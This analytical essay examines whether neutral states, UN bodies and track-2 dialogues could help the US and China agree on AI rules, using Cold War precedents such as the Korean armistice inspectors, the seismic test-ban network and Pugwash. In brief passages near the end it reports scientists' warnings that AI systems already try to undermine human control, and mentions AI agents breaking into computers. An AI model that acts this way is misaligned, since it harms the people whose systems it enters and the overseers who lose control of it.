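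- Patrick Regan found that civil conflicts lasted longer after neutral interventions than after biased ones. He was counting military and economic interventions, though, and sending weapons to one side can shorten a war without persuading anyone of anything.

Bernd Beber (2012), however, argues from theory and data in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* that biased mediators are relatively ineffective.

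Fey and Ramsay reanalysed Dixon's disputes to separate mediators who only carried information from those who did more. They found that carrying information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended, unless the mediator had outside sources. They also cite Burcu Savun's finding that mediators are more effective when they have good information of their own. This supports the theory fairly well, although finding no significant effect in a few hundred disputes doesn't prove that there is none.

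The main weakness of all these studies is that nobody assigns mediators at random. Suppose mediation raises the chance of a settlement from 80% to 90% in easy disputes and from 20% to 30% in hard ones. If nine in ten mediated disputes are hard and nine in ten unmediated disputes are easy, 36% of the mediated disputes will end in a settlement, compared with 74% of the others. Mediation would look harmful even though it helped in both kinds of dispute. Mediation can also look more effective than it is, because a government that fears the embarrassment of failure may offer to mediate only when success is likely.

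Comparing biased with unbiased mediators is no more reliable. Beber argues that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to become its mediators. If he is right, the records contain few of the cases that would show what a good mediator can do. Statistical controls help only if researchers can measure what made a dispute hard to resolve, and a government's private willingness to compromise is difficult to measure even decades later.

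The samples are also a poor match for the United States and China. Many of the successful mediators could reward or punish the parties, but no middle power has much leverage of that kind over either country. It would have to rely mostly on providing information, which several studies found to be the least effective form of mediation, according to Fey and Ramsay.

### A US ally, a non-aligned state and a UN body

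In Kydd's theory, an American ally should be most useful for convincing American officials. Suppose they doubt that China would cut off mineral exports in response to new chip controls. They might believe a warning from British or Japanese officials, because neither government would want the United States to make a needless concession. Chinese officials would have little reason to believe the same ally if it told them that the United States would stand firm.

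But friendship isn't enough if the ally has a lot to lose from a conflict. South Korea depends so heavily on selling chips to China that it could suffer more than the United States would, so its k in the example may be too high. American officials could reasonably suspect that Seoul would urge restraint whatever it thought Beijing would do. The ally must also know something that Washington doesn't. British intelligence agencies already share a great deal with the Americans, so a Japanese or German company with factories in China might have more to add.

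Beijing would also need a mediator close to it. Pakistan, which buys most of its weapons from China, would have a better chance than Britain of persuading Chinese officials that Washington was serious. Two partial mediators, each advising the government it was closer to, might together be credible to both governments, which an indifferent mediator cannot be, according to Kydd's theory.

A non-aligned state is less persuasive when it urges concessions. If both governments think that India or Singapore mainly wants to avoid disruption, they will expect it to recommend restraint to everyone. Kydd mentions a possible exception, a mediator that agrees with each side on a different issue. India might be credible in Washington on Indian Ocean security and in Beijing on developing countries' access to AI. Tran's swing states, which have ties to both powers, therefore look more useful than states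 with no stake in either issue.

Non-aligned states seem better suited to vouching. Singapore would have much to fear if either great power came to dominate AI by breaking an agreement, so it might prefer no agreement to one that either side exploited. It also hopes to work with both for decades, which gives it a reputation to protect. But its dependence on trade makes it less credible, because a government desperate for calm may call both sides trustworthy even if they aren't. Singapore would be more convincing if it had refused to vouch for somebody in the past.

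A UN body has a similar problem if its staff think their job is to prevent conflict above all else. It could be more credible if its head were accountable for the accuracy of its reports and had the authority to say publicly when it could not vouch for a government. Impartiality would help it most in confidential talks like those Hörner and colleagues describe. Mediators of this kind are common, since single states make up less than a third of the mediators in their crisis data.

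But a UN body could find it hard to keep secrets from member states that fund it and lend it staff. It might also find it hard to give up on talks, because member states usually want them to continue. A mediator whose mandate requires her to keep trying cannot threaten to leave. The Secretary-General could reduce this problem by appointing an envoy for a fixed period, with written authority to end the talks without anyone else's approval.

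### What evidence would settle the question

Researchers would learn more by asking what a mediator said to whom than by labelling her biased or neutral for a whole dispute. For each message, they would need to know which terms she preferred, how much a conflict would hurt her, whether she had her own sources of information, and whether the listener acted differently afterwards. Kydd's theory predicts that a warning about the other side's resolve works best when it comes from the listener's friend, and that an assurance about the other side's honesty works best when it comes from someone who would hate to see either side cheated. Declassified records could show whether leaders revised their opinion of a rival after hearing from a mediator, or had already decided to compromise and used her as an excuse.

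Chance sometimes decides who mediates, and these cases are especially valuable because studying them would avoid the worst of the selection problem. When the chair of an international body rotates alphabetically, for example, a crisis may fall to a friendly chair or a neutral one regardless of how hard the crisis is. There may be too few such cases for firm conclusions.

An experiment could address AI more directly. Former American and Chinese officials could play out a simulated crisis in which one side considers tightening chip controls and is warned that the other will retaliate. The organisers would choose at random whether the warning came from a friendly government, a non-aligned one or a UN envoy. If the friendly government persuaded half of the teams it warned and the envoy 30%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 90 teams for each type of messenger. Recruiting that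 many former officials would be hard, and players would face no real consequences for ignoring good advice. Even so, the results would give evidence of how Americans and Chinese decide whom to believe on AI, which the existing data don't provide.

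## What neutral and non-aligned states achieved in the Cold War

Over four decades of the Cold War, neutral and non-aligned states offered the United States and the Soviet Union inspectors, draft treaties, scientific data and compromise wording. The superpowers accepted some of these offers but not others.

### Inspectors for the Korean armistice

In the talks to end the Korean War, the American-led UN Command wanted each side to inspect the other freely, so that neither could rearm in secret. The North Korean and Chinese negotiators refused. In December 1951 they suggested neutral inspectors who would work only at agreed "ports of entry", according to Zala, Steiner and Bär (2023), in *Die Schweiz und die NNSC*, an edition of Swiss diplomatic documents. The UN Command proposed Switzerland, Sweden and Norway. The North Korean and Chinese negotiators proposed Poland, Czechoslovakia and the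 Soviet Union, which had armed North Korea. In May 1952 the two sides compromised on two countries each by dropping Norway and the Soviet Union.

Under the Korean armistice of 27 July 1953, a country counted as neutral if its combat forces had not fought in Korea, so two Soviet allies qualified. Switzerland's foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, told his colleagues that the Swiss would be the neutrals of one of the warring parties.

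Both sides promised to bring in no additional troops or weapons, but could replace soldiers one for one and worn-out weapons with similar ones. The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission had 20 inspection teams, with five for northern ports, five for southern ports and ten to investigate reported violations elsewhere. Half the officers on each team came from neutral countries nominated by the UN Command and half from those nominated by the other side, so either half could block a joint finding. The inspectors also had no right to examine the secret design of any weapon, according to the *Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command, on the one hand* (1953) in "The World and Japan" Database.

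The inspectors saw very little in North Korea. At Manpo, on the Chinese border, they checked about four trains a week, but only with two hours' notice and without seeing original documents, according to Jonsson's *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (2006). Their counts always matched the North Korean figures exactly. In November 1953 the head of the Swedish delegation, Sven Grafström, visited a railway station at Sinuiju with about 30 other people and found many boxes of apples.

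In October 1953 the UN Command asked for an inspection of the airfield at Uiju because it believed that North Korea had smuggled in jet fighters packed in containers. The Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the trip, and when a team finally arrived, it found no containers. The Swiss member then asked for the log that would have shown when the aircraft at the base had arrived, but the commander refused. The Poles and Czechoslovaks wanted to report that the aircraft had been there since the war, but the Swiss and Swedes would not agree, so the commission sent no report.

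Inspection worked better in the South at first, although President Syngman Rhee's government never considered the commission neutral. From April 1954, inspectors met restrictions there similar to those in the North. North Korea had allowed no port inspections since February, according to Zala and colleagues. By May 1956 only three teams were left on each side, according to Papers Past's *Korean Truce Supervision*, a newspaper report of the time. On 31 May the UN Command suspended inspections in the South, calling this a "remedial step" that would last as long as the communist side failed to comply, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. On 21 June 1957 the Command also renounced the ban on new weapons, and American nuclear missiles arrived in South Korea the following January.

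The Americans' complaint about obstruction was largely fair, but they also wanted to modernise their own weapons. In late 1956 their commander in Korea was still recommending that Washington dissolve the commission and suspend the weapons clause, according to the US State Department's *CINCUNC Views on NNSC and Paragraph 13(d) of the Korean Armistice Agreement*. The commission was probably most useful before its inspections began, because it gave the two sides an alternative to inspecting each other. Swiss officials thought there would have been no armistice without it. Jonsson finds that after 1957 both Koreas wanted it to stay.

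### The memorandum of 1962

In March 1962 a new disarmament committee began work in Geneva. It included eight countries outside the two alliances: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). The hardest issue was how to enforce a ban on underground nuclear tests, because a small explosion can look like an earthquake. Western governments wanted international control posts and compulsory inspections. The Soviet government regarded both as cover for spying.

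On 16 April the eight countries submitted a joint memorandum. They suggested relying on national observation posts and sending the data to a commission of scientists, "possibly from non-aligned countries", as a delegate quoted the memorandum in the records of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee. If the scientists could not explain an event, a government could invite them to visit the site.

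The eight sponsors' memorandum did not make clear whether a government could refuse a visit. The Soviet delegates insisted that visits depended on an invitation, and the Americans called this a misreading. Such ambiguity can help to start negotiations, and the sponsors told the committee that they were not proposing a complete treaty. But it also let each superpower endorse the memorandum without giving anything up. The Soviets repeatedly accepted the memorandum as a basis for agreement, and one Western delegate asked when they had ever shown real willingness to negotiate on it.

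The Americans were not keen on the eight countries' memorandum either. In the US State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, American diplomats reported that their approach would keep working as long as the Soviet delegation stayed rigid, but that they would be in a "difficult position" if the Soviets produced a draft treaty based on the memorandum. The United States had resumed atmospheric tests nine days after the eight countries proposed the memorandum.

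The United Nations General Assembly backed the memorandum on 6 November 1962. By early 1963 the superpowers had narrowed their dispute to the number of inspections a year. The Soviet Union offered two or three, the United States wanted seven, and they never agreed. In July, American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow without the eight countries and agreed in less than two weeks to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They signed the treaty on 5 August. It left underground tests legal, so it needed neither inspectors nor a commission of scientists.

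The eight countries may have made it more embarrassing for the superpowers to fail, but it is hard to find a clause in the treaty that exists because of them. The United States and Britain had themselves proposed this kind of limited ban in August 1962. The idea of an international group of scientists working on data from national stations was more successful in later years.

### Sweden and the seismologists

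Sweden returned to the idea on 26 March 1976 with two papers on monitoring a test ban. On 22 July the Geneva committee set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could cooperate to detect seismic events, according to Console's *The GSE Story*. Governments appointed the experts, and both superpowers took part. Swedes chaired the group, but Frode Ringdal of Norway, a NATO member, was its scientific secretary for all twenty years, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna.

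The scientists worked on how to pool seismic data, a more manageable problem than whether anyone should stop testing, which they did not have to decide. A seismic station records when a wave arrives and how strong it is, and a data centre with arrival times from several stations can calculate where and when the event happened. This requires common formats, reliable communications and agreed procedures, which the experts worked out largely by trying them. In early exchanges they used the World Meteorological Organization's network for sending weather data. A report to the Conference on Disarmament, the committee's successor, included draft instructions for a full exercise.

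They held that exercise in 1984 and a second in 1991. The third began on 1 January 1995 and drew on more than 200 facilities, including stations that detected sound waves in the air and sea or sampled the air for radioactive particles, according to North and Stead. Governments meanwhile completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996. On 20 February 2000 the treaty organisation's data centre in Vienna took over from the third exercise.

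Ringdal (1996) credits the group with making seismic monitoring the most advanced of the treaty's four detection methods. He was not a disinterested judge, but the direct handover from the group's trial to the treaty's data centre supports his claim. The treaty also avoids the need for members such as Poland and Sweden to agree on a verdict, which paralysed the Korean commission. The data centre processes and distributes the measurements, and each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test.

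The group's seismologists gave the negotiators a system that already worked and would have taken many years to build from scratch. But the group did not make the superpowers want a ban. Negotiations on the treaty began only in 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up, and the United States and China have signed it but not ratified it.

### Six leaders and a private agreement

On 22 May 1984 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania jointly appealed for nuclear disarmament. Parliamentarians for World Order had spent a year preparing the statement, according to *Non-aligned nations urge disarmament* (Pendergrast, 1984). Greece belonged to NATO, so the six were not all neutral or non-aligned. When they met in Delhi in January 1985, the superpowers had just agreed to resume arms talks. India's foreign secretary said that the six "possibly had something to do with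 it" (Los Angeles Times, 1985), but he offered no evidence beyond the timing.

In October 1985, the six countries asked Reagan and Gorbachev to stop testing nuclear weapons for 12 months and offered to help arrange third-party verification, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985), which relied on the Soviet news agency Tass. Gorbachev had already halted Soviet tests that summer, which UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, treats as a case study in acting without waiting for the other side. The United States kept testing. A British minister, Baroness Young, told the House of Lords that a halt would not be "adequately verifiable" even with the six countries' help, according to Hansard.

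Verification was only part of the American objection. Reagan also argued that the United States had to keep testing to be sure its weapons worked, as the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. Even the best monitoring could not have answered that argument. van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a ban misrepresented the uncertainties of seismic monitoring so that testing could continue. The six leaders met again at Ixtapa in Mexico in August 1986, and in January 1988 they proposed that the UN monitor a ban, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Disarmament call*. By then the Soviet Union had resumed testing too.

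On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group that opposed nuclear testing, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. NRDC wanted to prove that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, according to its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). American and Soviet scientists already had other unofficial contacts, such as the Pugwash conferences.

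Researchers from three American universities set up the project's first seismic station in Kazakhstan on 9 July 1986, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. *On building seismic stations* (1986) records that on the same day the Soviet leadership told its foreign ministry to inform Washington that the Soviet Union supported the scientists' agreement. The project therefore had official backing on the Soviet side, but the US government had no connection with it and said it was sceptical.

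The new stations recorded no Soviet nuclear explosions because the halt was still in force. They were still useful for measuring how well seismic waves travel through the local rock, which monitors need to know. In September 1987 American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions near the site to test how sensitive the equipment was.

Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), writing in Russian, claim that the project got the official negotiations moving. It may have helped by showing that the Soviet Union would admit American scientists to a region it had long kept closed. But Reagan had already invited Soviet scientists to Nevada in March 1986, two months before the agreement. He wanted to show them an American method of measuring the size of explosions, which could verify existing limits on tests without a ban, according to the Reagan Library (1986). The two governments ran a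 joint experiment in 1988. The United States had still not accepted a ban, and the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that it carried out six underground tests while the Soviet technicians were in Nevada preparing for the experiment.

### Compromise texts in the Helsinki process

Neutral states had more success in helping to negotiate agreements. On 1 August 1975, 35 countries signed the Helsinki Final Act, which covered European borders, trade and human rights. According to Nuenlist, historians generally agree that Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland were crucial to the compromises between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The rules helped them because every state had to consent to the text, so neither alliance could outvote the rest.

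At the second follow-up meeting, which opened in Madrid in November 1980, the neutral and non-aligned countries tried to broker another deal. The Soviet Union wanted a conference on disarmament in Europe, while Western governments wanted stronger promises on human rights. On 16 December 1981 the group produced a 33-page draft that covered every chapter of the Final Act. According to a British minister in Hansard, much of its wording came from passages the delegates had already provisionally accepted. But Poland's government had imposed martial law three days earlier, and the draft stalled because Western governments were unwilling to sign a new text on human rights with that government.

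The group revised its text and tried again in 1983. In April its leaders wrote to Margaret Thatcher, conceding that a compromise could not satisfy everyone and urging a prompt decision (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, 1983). Her government called the draft "a useful basis" that needed improvements (Hansard, 1983). The last obstacle was Malta, a member of the group, which held out for weeks over a meeting on Mediterranean security. The conference ended on 9 September.

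*The CSCE Follow-up Meeting in Vienna (1986-1989)* (2020) argues that the mere existence of the neutral and non-aligned group helped to keep the CSCE process alive through the disputes over Afghanistan, Poland and missiles in Europe. The Madrid agreement led to a conference in Stockholm, where in 1986 the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspections of military activities on its territory. The neutral countries' achievement was to write down the bargain in a form that neither alliance had to accept as the other's proposal. They did not create the bargain, since each alliance already wanted something from the other.

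### What the successes had in common

The six leaders and the American environmental group need separate rows here, because they asked for different things.

| Case | Access | Technical skill | Superpower consent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean inspectors | Needed ports and airfields; met obstruction | Enough, but little to inspect | To the commission, not to thorough checks | Began just after a war |
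| 1962 memorandum | Needed invitations to suspicious sites | Outlined a scientific system | In words only | Both sides still wanted to test |
| Seismic experts | Needed only data that states chose to send | High, and tested in trials | To joint research, not to a ban | Ready when treaty talks began |
| Six leaders | Needed a halt to monitor | Available, but never used | The US refused a halt | The Soviet Union had stopped alone |
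| American and Soviet scientists | Reached the area of the Soviet test site | High | Soviet support, American scepticism | Soviet leaders wanted to display their halt |
| Helsinki group | Needed no secrets | Skilled drafting | Both alliances wanted a deal | First draft failed; revision succeeded |

Consent explains most of these results, but a government can consent to an intermediary without accepting the intermediary's purpose. North Korea let inspectors in but gave them almost nothing to inspect. The seismologists avoided this problem because they asked for little. Governments that sent data to Geneva did not have to stop testing, so even those that opposed a ban could take part.

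The neutral states' two clearest successes, the seismic system and the Helsinki texts, did not require anyone to enter a secret site. The foreigners who set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site were Americans, and Soviet leaders presumably admitted them because they wanted to convince Americans. A Swedish team might have been more impartial, but fewer people in Washington would have listened to it. Even so, Reagan's officials had little reason to trust the American group, because it wanted testing to end. This fits Kydd's theory that listeners believe messengers who share their preferences.

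Skill seems to have mattered most when the work could still be used once political conditions improved. Nobody in 1976 knew when the superpowers would negotiate a full test ban, but the experts' methods were still useful eighteen years later. The Helsinki draft was also still usable after a long delay. The six leaders' offer was useful only if both superpowers stopped testing at the same time, so it could not be saved for later.

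These cases are well known, so they are weak evidence of how often such efforts succeed. Improving relations between the superpowers could also explain much of the progress after 1985. The record supports the claim that neutral states can prepare an agreement that the great powers later decide they want, but there is much less evidence that neutral states can make the great powers want one.

### Why seismology is an imperfect guide to AI

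Sweden could learn a good deal about Soviet weapons from its own territory, because an underground explosion shakes the earth and stations in other countries record it with or without the tester's consent. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF, 1996), a one-kiloton explosion corresponds to an earthquake of about magnitude 4.25. On a common formula, in which magnitude rises by about 0.75 for each tenfold increase in explosive power, a 20-kiloton test, roughly the size of many early tests, would register about 5.2. The NSF also pointed out that research stations outside the official monitoring system could record a secret test.

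Even this evidence was incomplete, because a country could muffle a small test by setting it off in a large cavity, and outsiders might mistake it for an earthquake. That is why the superpowers argued for so long about inspections.

AI training is harder to monitor from abroad than nuclear testing, because a training run that passes an agreed limit sends out no seismic waves for monitors in Stockholm or Singapore to detect. Satellites can photograph a data centre and measure its heat, and an electricity company knows how much power it uses. But the same chips could be training a new model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather.

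A forbidden run could also be inconspicuous. A thousand H100 chips working at half their peak speed could reach the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, 10^24 operations, in about 23 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would use roughly 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a large hospital. Larger runs need more power, but outsiders would still have to infer what the computers were doing from how much electricity they used.

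Some effects of AI cross borders. A laboratory in any country can test a model once its developer has released it. An agent that breaks into foreign computers may leave traces in their logs, and several governments could pool those logs as the seismologists pooled seismic arrival times. Neither the United States nor China would have to open its laboratories to outsiders for this, although the logs would reveal only break-ins that had already happened.

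For monitoring AI training, the Korean commission is the closer precedent. Inspectors who counted chips at declared data centres but had no right to examine the models would be doing much the same job as the commission's teams, who counted weapons at declared ports but could not examine their design. Like those teams, they would also have to worry about undeclared sites and whether the host had falsified its paperwork.

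## Do unofficial talks and neutral venues change what governments do?

American and Chinese officials would have to agree on a rule before inspectors could check compliance, and they have held few talks on AI. Since 2019, scientists, retired officials and other private citizens from the two countries have met more often. They hope to influence their governments, but it is hard to tell whether they do.

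### How a private conversation could reach a government

In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Rani describes two ways track 2 talks might make relations between great powers safer. Participants may work out new policies, or they may exchange information and learn to trust each other, which makes agreements easier to reach. New policies matter only if someone takes them home and an official acts on them.

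The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, in Beijing, have run talks on AI and national security since October 2019. The participants explained their methods in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Early on, they found that they lacked shared definitions, so they wrote a glossary of AI terms and published it in August 2024. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they compared definitions that each government's agencies had already published and did not try to invent compromises.

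In 2018 China told a UN meeting that an unacceptable autonomous weapon is one that, among other things, nobody can switch off once it has started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a Chinese promise not to build "autonomous weapons" might rule out very little.

Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought the most useful exercise was an exchange of memos on how AI can fail. If American officers believe their Chinese counterparts don't understand the faults of a targeting system, they will expect China to deploy it early and will feel pressure to do the same. A Chinese memo describing those faults gives the Americans less reason to hurry.

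The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of them, wrote the scenarios so that players couldn't tell which country had caused the accident. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side. Each team also showed the other what it feared most by the scenarios it chose.

Unofficial talks give officials deniability. R. David Edelman, an American participant who used to work in government, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that outsiders can test an idea and governments can disown the result. He adds that officials rarely have time to study such ideas in depth.

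Finally, participants may move into government. Henry Kissinger attended a Pugwash meeting as a professor in 1967 and was running American foreign policy from the White House two years later. People also move from government into unofficial talks. Colin Kahl, who leads the American team in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, was the Pentagon's policy chief until 2023.

Private citizens are not necessarily more candid than officials, though. The Chinese team has been more sceptical than the American one that AI will soon match human abilities across the board, and one Chinese participant said many of her country's companies concentrate on practical applications. If this is true, the United States has less reason to race. But Chinese experts would have a motive to say it even if it were false, so American officials may discount it.

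### The evidence from Pugwash

The Pugwash Conferences are the usual precedent for unofficial talks. They began in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, with money from the businessman Cyrus Eaton, and brought together scientists from both Cold War blocs and the non-aligned countries. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits them with influencing several agreements, including the 1963 test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

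The 1972 treaty limited missiles that shoot down other missiles. American scientists had concluded that such defences were dangerous. If one country builds them, its rival can respond by building more warheads. In a crisis, they also give each side a reason to strike first, because its defences would then face only the missiles the other side had left.

Rani, who relies largely on the work of the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, finds strong evidence that Pugwash changed participants' minds. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who met him before and after thought the meetings had persuaded him.

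The evidence that Soviet scientists then persuaded their government is weak. The scientists had access to Leonid Brezhnev and other leaders, but almost no record survives of what they told those leaders. Soviet officials used the American argument in negotiations, but they could have learned it from American officials. The Soviet government also wanted an arms control agreement, and if it already doubted that missile defences would work, it gave up little by limiting them.

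Rani thinks it about equally likely that the leaders would have agreed anyway and that the scientists' concerns were crucial. That judgement is reasonable, but it doesn't fit well with Rani's description of the case as a "big win" for track 2. Rani also finds no sign that the idea of limiting missile defences came from Pugwash, or that the two governments used Pugwash to exchange information about their plans.

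Pugwash helped produce a new idea in 1962, when American and Soviet scientists proposed using sealed, automatic seismic stations to monitor a nuclear test ban. A few months later, in December, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered in an official letter to accept three of the stations on Soviet territory, but the 1963 test ban treaty did not include them.

Some of the best evidence is testimony. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, summarises a report by the historian Paul Rubinson in which people closely involved in negotiating the 1963 and 1972 treaties credit Pugwash directly. Mikhail Gorbachev also told Joseph Rotblat, a founder of the conferences, that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. Gorbachev was well placed to know what had influenced him, but he may have exaggerated their influence out of kindness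 to Rotblat. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, lists the privacy of the meetings among the obstacles to research on their influence.

Pugwash's claims about its own influence call for more caution. According to British Pugwash (2025), the network helped end the Vietnam War because its French participants opened a secret channel to Ho Chi Minh in 1967. Robert McNamara, then the US defence secretary, later said the channel had laid the foundation for the Paris peace talks. But it closed in October 1967 without a deal, the talks began only after President Johnson had restricted the bombing of the North, and American troops fought on until 1973.

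Pugwash, like the neutral states' best-known efforts, may not be typical. An arms control researcher made this point about Pugwash in a comment on Rani's report. Rani replied that the aim was to see how much good the best dialogues can do, since a few big successes may account for most of the benefit. This is a fair reason to study Pugwash, but studying it doesn't show how many dialogues achieve nothing.

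### Did experts write the Lima statement?

The AI dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua has the best claim to have influenced governments. In April 2024, Brookings reported that the two teams agreed that humans, not AI, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed much the same principle in Lima that November. Andrew Forrest, the Australian mining magnate whose Minderoo Foundation helps to fund the dialogue, said this progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". The Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, has also funded the talks.

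But governments don't need a glossary to state that humans should control nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted the principle for its own forces in 2022, when Kahl was at the Pentagon, so on the American side the idea may well have travelled from the government to the dialogue. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported that by November 2023 Washington was pressing for rules on military AI and China seemed receptive on nuclear command. The American think tank CNAS (2026) attributes the Lima agreement to "a year of grinding diplomacy".

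The experts may still have influenced Beijing, for example by assuring Chinese officials that the commitment was safe to make. No public evidence seems to show whether the officials who approved the text had read the dialogue's work.

The two teams of experts also agreed that AI weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under appropriate human oversight. Neither point appears in the Lima statement, and only Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding comes close to the second. The governments have therefore jointly published only one of the three principles on which the experts agreed, and it was probably the easiest.

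The dialogue also did little to prepare the official talks in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, called them "shambolic" because the delegations arrived with different expectations of the agenda. The unofficial teams had met nine times by then and included people with excellent contacts in both governments, but the understanding they reached apparently did not carry over to those governments.

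The persistence of these talks may be more valuable than their influence on any one text. The teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026 (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). The governments had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). When they decided to resume, each could call on people who had spent years arguing with the other side.

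### Other channels between the two countries

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are closer to Pugwash in style because leading scientists run them. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first, near Oxford, in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI labs, organises the meetings. Other participants have included Geoffrey Hinton, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

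Each meeting has produced a statement. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed banning the development of AI that can copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice that September, they called for international agreements on AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they warned that some systems already try to undermine human control. They presented the Beijing and Shanghai statements to senior Chinese officials, who welcomed the first enthusiastically, according to the organisers.

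Xi's request in Shenzhen that AI always remain under human control sounds like the Shanghai statement, but the scientists cannot have introduced the phrase. The Chinese government had used almost the same words in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, about two weeks before the scientists first met. They may have given officials a clearer idea of how people could lose control of AI, but Xi's wording is not evidence that they did.

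Other groups include more former officials and business people:

- The National Committee on US-China Relations and the China-US Green Fund held their eighth track 2 dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) covers chips and AI, and the participants discussed how the governments could communicate more. Many others wanted the same, so the official dialogue agreed in 2026 is weak evidence of the group's influence.
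- Chinese agencies met think tanks and an American delegation that included the Asia Society in Beijing on 25 August 2026, with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Chinese officials were in the room a month before Xi visited Washington, so an idea would not have had far to travel. But no official text seems to credit the meeting.
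- Experts with close government ties met in Thailand in May 2024, at about the same time as the official talks in Geneva, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). The timing could have let them follow up on what officials had discussed, but it does not show that they did.

### What a neutral host adds

A host in a third country solves several small problems. Neither delegation has to visit the rival's capital or appear to be asking for something. The host can also issue visas, keep reporters away and pay for the hotel.

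Strict neutrality doesn't seem to matter much. Brookings describes its venues as neutral countries, but the ninth round was in Munich, and Germany belongs to NATO. When both governments want to talk, they can meet in many places. In 2025, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed on a tariff truce in Geneva, then met again in London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. Three of those five cities are in NATO countries.

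Switzerland still has advantages as a venue, because Geneva hosts many UN bodies and diplomats from both countries already work there. In September 2026, Bill Bishop used his newsletter *Sinocism* to propose a permanent US–China dialogue on AI that would meet every quarter in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland. Scott Bessent and He Lifeng would lead it and attend in person at least twice a year. Each two-day meeting would have sessions for leaders, senior officials and technical experts, and working groups would continue between meetings.

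Bishop's plan is for Washington and Beijing to send senior people to talks hosted by Switzerland four times a year. Nuclear weapons would top the agenda, which would also cover biological risks, safety tests and reports of AI incidents. Bishop would include China's army and its Ministry of State Security, because civilian regulators cannot speak for them. He drafted the plan with OpenAI's Astra model and doubts that politics will allow it. The design is sensible, but Switzerland would provide only the venue. If the two governments were willing to send such senior people that often, they would already have overcome the main obstacle.

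Switzerland also plans to host an AI summit in 2027, the next in the series after New Delhi. A summit with dozens of delegations is poorly suited to confidential bargaining, though the United States and China could meet on the sidelines. The host has little say over whom the two countries send. At a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in the summer of 2026, the United States took part only at working level, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

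The help Singapore offers is more technical. Singapore's second scientific exchange on AI safety, in May 2026, included participants from Huawei and Fudan University, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). Huawei has been under American export restrictions since 2019, so inviting its engineers would be awkward for an American university. In Singapore they can discuss safety research with people from many countries, and a government institute can continue the work afterwards.

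The Gulf states can offer money, security and rulers who make decisions quickly. Qatar hosted the talks that led to the 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban, and Saudi Arabia hosted American and Russian officials in 2025. But the United Arab Emirates wants American chips for its own data centres, so it would have a stake in any talks on chip controls. The Gulf states also restrict speech, which makes them a poor choice for a meeting that includes outspoken critics of governments or companies.

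### Campaigners and company employees

Civil society groups can also put public pressure on governments. AI Safety Connect, for example, brings together officials, companies and academics twice a year, around AI summits and the UN General Assembly, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Such meetings give campaigners access to officials they might otherwise reach only through the press.

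Employees of AI companies have more leverage than most campaigners, because people who build frontier models know things about them that outsiders have to guess, and their employers would struggle to replace them. In July 2026, a group of these employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later, leaders of some twenty countries signed the Call for Control. But the leaders might well have acted without the letter, since the recent break-ins by AI systems cited in the Call could have prompted both documents.

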